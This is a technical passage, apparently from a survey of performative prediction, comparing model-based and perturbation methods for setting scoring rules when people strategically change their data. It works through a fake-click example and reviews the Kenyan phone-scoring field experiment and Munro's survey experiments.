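Izzo, Ying and Zou use a model of the data inside a gradient method in *How to Learn When Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021). Their performative gradient descent is the earlier version of the method for slow responses described above, and it assumes that people respond at once. It starts from a formula for the full gradient. If p(z; β) is the probability density of the data under rule β, then

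∇L(β) = E[∂ℓ(z; β)/∂β] + E[ℓ(z; β) · ∂log p(z; β)/∂β]

The first term is the direct part, and the second is the response part, which gives the change in average loss as some data points become more likely and others less likely. Hikima and Takeda note that a planner who knows p can use this formula to reach a stationary point quickly, but planners rarely know p.

Izzo and colleagues assume that the density has a known shape, such as a normal distribution, and that the rule affects only a few of its parameters, such as the mean. In each round, the planner estimates these parameters from the latest data and compares them with those from recent rounds to see how fast they change with each coefficient. The formula then converts those rates into a gradient.

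For the weight on clicks, once the intercept has removed the average error, the response part is β1² times the rate at which the variance of clicks rises with β1. At the stable rule this gives the correct value, 0.25. If the platform estimated that rate from 500 producers at a weight 0.1 above the stable one and 500 at a weight 0.1 below, the standard error of the response part would be about 0.39. The perturbation method's standard error for the full slope is 0.52, so tracking the variance reduces the error only a little. If the platform assumes that the response is proportional to the weight, it can compare weights of 0 and 1 instead, which lowers the standard error to about 0.13.

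In Hikima and Takeda's comparison, performative gradient descent needs on the order of K^1.5 ε^(−4) observations to reduce the gradient's length to ε, compared with K²ε^(−5) for their own best method. But the guarantee for performative gradient descent includes an extra error term from errors in the estimated parameters.

Miller and colleagues fit the response once instead of in every round. Besides their condition for a convex loss, *Outside the Echo Chamber* contains a two-stage method for data that shift in a straight line as the coefficients change:

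1. The planner deploys a range of random rules and regresses people's characteristics on the coefficients they faced. This gives a matrix A, whose entries are the shift in each characteristic per unit of each coefficient.
2. The planner collects data under one rule, uses A to shift them to where they would lie under any other rule, and chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the shifted data.

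Hikima and Takeda describe this method as assuming that the data have a mean of Aβ and that their distribution around the mean does not depend on the rule. Fake clicks violate the second part of the assumption. A platform that used the method would correctly find that clicks shift by 0.75β1 on average, but would treat every post as if its producer had a γ of 0.75. It would therefore keep a weight of 1, subtract 0.75 from every prediction and have a loss of 1.188. Retraining reaches a lower loss of 1.125 without any model of behaviour. The platform needs the more general location-scale families in Miller and colleagues' theory, which also let the spread of the data change with the rule.

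### When the response is curved

Suppose that producers buy γβ1² fake clicks instead of γβ1, so they buy few when clicks carry little weight but rapidly buy more as the weight increases. A cautious platform tries only weights of 0 and 0.4, then fits a straight line to the results. The average post has 0.12 fake clicks at a weight of 0.4, so the line predicts an average of 0.3 at a weight of 1, but the true average is 0.75.

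The platform would choose a weight of 0.949 and an intercept of −0.270, and expect a loss of 1.027, but the actual loss would be 1.277. The table shows the results after the platform has also corrected the intercept by monitoring its average error. These results leave out sampling error.

| Method | Weight β1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted at weights 0 and 0.4 | 0.949 | 1.139 |
| Retraining | 0.893 | 1.107 |
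| Straight line fitted at weights 0 and 1 | 0.805 | 1.089 |
| Best rule | 0.807 | 1.089 |

The same wrong model gives almost the best rule when it is fitted at weights 0 and 1, but a worse rule than retraining when the cautious platform fits it. The best weight lies between 0 and 1, so a line fitted at those two weights cannot be far wrong there. The cautious platform relied on its line at weights more than twice as high as any it had tried.

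In *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2024), Lin and Zrnic study wrong models in general. Their planner chooses a family of models for the response, fits one to data collected under several rules, and deploys the best rule according to the fitted model. They show that this can do far better than model-free methods if the model is not too wrong. Their bound on the loss has a statistical error that shrinks as data accumulate, and an error from the wrong model that remains however much data the planner collects.

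A moderately wrong model can be good enough. Suppose the model predicts every rule's loss to within m of its true loss, and the planner chooses the rule with the lowest predicted loss. The chosen rule's true loss is at most m above its predicted loss. Its predicted loss is no higher than that of the best rule, which is at most m above the best rule's true loss. The chosen rule's true loss is therefore at most 2m above the best rule's. The gap can be much smaller, because an error that is the same for every rule does not affect the choice.

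A platform can also test whether the response is curved by assigning a weight of 0.5 to another 500 producers. A straight line through the results at weights 0 and 1 would predict an average of 0.375 fake clicks, while the curved response would produce 0.19. The gap is more than three standard errors.

### Using the loss without modelling people

A planner who distrusts every model of behaviour still knows their own loss function. Hikima and colleagues (2025) use this knowledge in a guided zeroth-order method. Like the methods in earlier sections, it perturbs the coefficients at random, but it uses the known loss to choose better step directions.

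In the click example, this kind of knowledge helps most with the intercept, β0. At the naive rule, the platform can calculate the slope for β0 from the average prediction error of 1,000 producers, with a standard error of about 0.07, compared with about 0.77 for the perturbation estimate. This calculation gives the full slope only because there is no response part for β0. For β1, the platform would still have to learn the response part from noisy perturbations.

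The guarantee for the guided method does not reflect any such gain. Hikima and Takeda list its sample complexity as K⁴ε^(−6), well above the K²ε^(−6) for ordinary perturbations in several directions. Both figures are for the worst case, where the known part of the gradient may point the wrong way.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, give the latest full account of the Kenyan phone experiment mentioned earlier. To their knowledge, it is the first experiment to take a rule designed to anticipate manipulation and test it on people who could really manipulate it. They wanted to imitate apps that use applicants' phone behaviour to decide on small loans. Regulations prevented them from lending, so their app made weekly payments based on its predictions about people.

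Their model is the click example with many characteristics. If βk is the reward for one more unit of behaviour k, such as one more call, person i changes that behaviour by

γi βk/ck

where ck measures how costly the behaviour is to change and γi how easily this person changes it. The planner knows how γ varies across people but not the γ of the person it is scoring.

The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use. In each of the first 19 weeks, the researchers either offered a participant a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, or assigned a control week, when behaviour did not affect pay. They chose the behaviour and the size of the reward at random, and occasionally charged people for a behaviour instead of paying for it. These randomised rules resemble Munro's perturbations, but they are much larger, change one coefficient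 at a time and start from zero. The researchers also measured the change in behaviour itself, whereas Munro measures the change in the planner's result.

The data cover 7,966 person-weeks with such rewards. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though with a standard error of 16. An extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9 per cent easier, and people at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

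With ten behaviours, a full model would have 55 separate costs, because changing one behaviour may make another easier or harder to change. The data were too noisy to estimate most of these cross-effects, so Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero.

They then computed two rules for each of several personal characteristics. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors. The robust rule minimised the model's predicted error after people had responded to the rule. For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 shillings for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 for each outgoing text. The robust rule lowered the payment per call to 0.542 and the deduction per outgoing text to 0.107. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which people found harder to change.

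In the last eight weeks, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The experiment randomised which rule scored them and whether they could see its coefficients. Those who could see the coefficients also had a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

The table gives the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known the characteristic. The figures are root-mean-square errors averaged over eight characteristics.

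| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted if people know the coefficients | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, coefficients hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, coefficients shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people could see the coefficients, the robust rule reduced the error by 11 per cent, which was statistically significant (p = 0.021). When they could not, the difference was small and might be due to chance. Showing the coefficients raised the error by 23 per cent under the standard rule, but by only 9 per cent if the researchers also switched to the robust rule. In the paper's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report the same averages and a similar advantage for the robust rule, 4.11 against 4.68, among people who had never received a reward for the behaviours in their rule. The model's costs therefore also applied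 to people who had not helped to measure them.

### How much the Kenyan results prove

The model's prediction for the standard rule was far too high: it predicted an error of $7.78 when people knew the coefficients, but the actual error was $4.64. The robust rule's advantage was $0.51 instead of the predicted $3.76. The model still identified the better rule, much as Lin and Zrnic's analysis would suggest. Björkegren and colleagues think that the model works by avoiding rules that encourage manipulation, and that the costs of manipulation may not need precise measurement.

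A survey supports this to some extent. In it, 171 people, most of them online workers, guessed how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The correlation between their guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. In a simulation of the income rule, however, using costs based on the guesses reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For a rule that predicted intelligence, using the guesses made no real difference. The simulation assumes that people respond as the fitted model predicts, so it may exaggerate the gain.

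The experiment also tested the assumption that behaviour changes in proportion to the reward. Across behaviours, the response was close to linear, though people seemed to respond less to charges than to payments. This result is a better reason to assume a linear response in the click example than mathematical convenience.

The researchers chose characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules differed for them, so the average gain in the experiment is probably larger than it would be for a typical prediction task. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage of $0.19 was well within sampling error (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, and a flat payment to everyone would have had an error of about $3.6, roughly the same as either rule. The income results therefore provide little evidence about whether a lender should use such data at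 all.

Each challenge lasted less than a week. People with months to adapt might find easier ways to manipulate their data, such as software that sends texts automatically, and the measured costs would then be too high.

The experiment compared the robust rule with a standard one that the researchers never retrained. In simulations with the fitted model, retraining came close to matching the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining at all. But the model exaggerated the damage that manipulation did to standard rules, so these simulations may understate how well retraining works. No group in the experiment faced a rule found by perturbation either, so the experiment does not show which way of allowing for people's responses is better.

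### Munro's survey experiments

In the 2021 Mechanical Turk survey described earlier, Munro took one full step of the perturbation method. He fitted the first rule to 100 respondents who had no reason to change their answers and updated it using the results of the 400 who faced perturbed coefficients. He then tested the original and updated rules on new groups of 400.

The weight on car ownership fell from 17.9 to 9.0. This fits the idea that a planner should rely less on answers people can easily change, since claiming to own a car takes only a click. The same idea predicts a lower weight on education, which respondents could misreport just as easily, but that weight rose.

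Neither change is strong evidence, because Munro gives no standard errors for the gradient. He also set the step size for each characteristic by hand, so the size of the fall partly reflects his choice. Even the direction may have little to do with manipulation, because a regression on 100 people gives imprecise weights, and the full gradient includes the direct part, which would correct such errors even if everyone answered honestly. To isolate the effect of manipulation, Munro could have compared the updated rule with one refitted to the answers of the 400 perturbed respondents.

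The 2022 survey measured the response to a much larger change. Munro asked two waves of 316 people how much they liked mathematics, and then invited them to solve the equation 2x² − 5x = 3. A correct answer earned nothing in the first wave and $1 in the second.

| Share answering correctly | No reward | $1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 59% |
| People who like mathematics | 56% | 71% |
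| People who do not | 29% | 48% |

The overall rise is more than four standard errors, so the reward almost certainly changed behaviour. To see how this affects targeting, Munro imagines a planner who gives away calculators, and who gains 5 for each recipient who likes mathematics and loses 6 for each who does not. These values are assumptions, and only the answers come from the survey.

By Munro's figures, the average value of giving a calculator to someone who answered correctly fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. But the second wave happened to contain more people who like mathematics, 49 per cent against 43 per cent in the first. If both waves had contained 46 per cent, the share he uses in his simulations, the value would have fallen from about 0.84 to 0.13. The reward therefore made correct answers a much worse guide to who should get a calculator than his figures suggest.

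Munro fitted a model of behaviour to these two waves to simulate his Bayesian search, described earlier. The best rule in that simulation gives a calculator to 64 per cent of those who answer correctly. A planner who trusted the model could have calculated this figure from the 632 responses, without searching.

The calculation depends on how people respond to chances of a reward between the two extremes Munro tried. He assumes that costs are spread evenly, so the number who respond rises in proportion to the chance. Suppose instead that everyone who responded to a guaranteed reward would also respond to any chance above 30 per cent. The best chance would then be 30 per cent, with an average benefit of about 0.10 per person, compared with only 0.05 at 64 per cent. Two waves cannot distinguish these cases, but a third wave that rewarded half the correct answers could.

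### Choosing between the approaches

A model is most useful to a planner who can observe few people or rarely change the rule. In the Kenyan experiment, fewer than 100 participants faced each income rule with its coefficients shown. A perturbation experiment of that size would probably have given almost no information about the gradient, while the model could use thousands of person-weeks of data from participants who were rewarded for single behaviours.

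Modelling the response also helps when outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender using perturbations must wait to see who repays before taking each step. To fit a model of the response, the lender only needs to see how applicants' behaviour changes, which may take a week, and can combine this with older repayment records. This assumes that applicants' changes in behaviour don't affect their ability to repay. If some applicants respond by managing their money better, the old records will understate how many repay.

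Perturbations are more attractive to a platform that has many users and sees results quickly, especially if people can respond in ways it does not measure. For example, a seller might model how customers change their browsing but overlook those who leave because they dislike personalised prices. A perturbation experiment that counts the lost purchases includes this effect even if the seller did not anticipate it.

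The planner can also use a model to find a promising rule, then use perturbations to check it. In the curved click example, the cautious platform stopped at a weight of 0.949, where the loss rises with the weight at a rate of about 0.76. With perturbations of 0.1, about 2,000 producers would be enough to detect that slope. The check requires more producers when the model's rule is closer to the best one, but the platform then has less to gain by moving.
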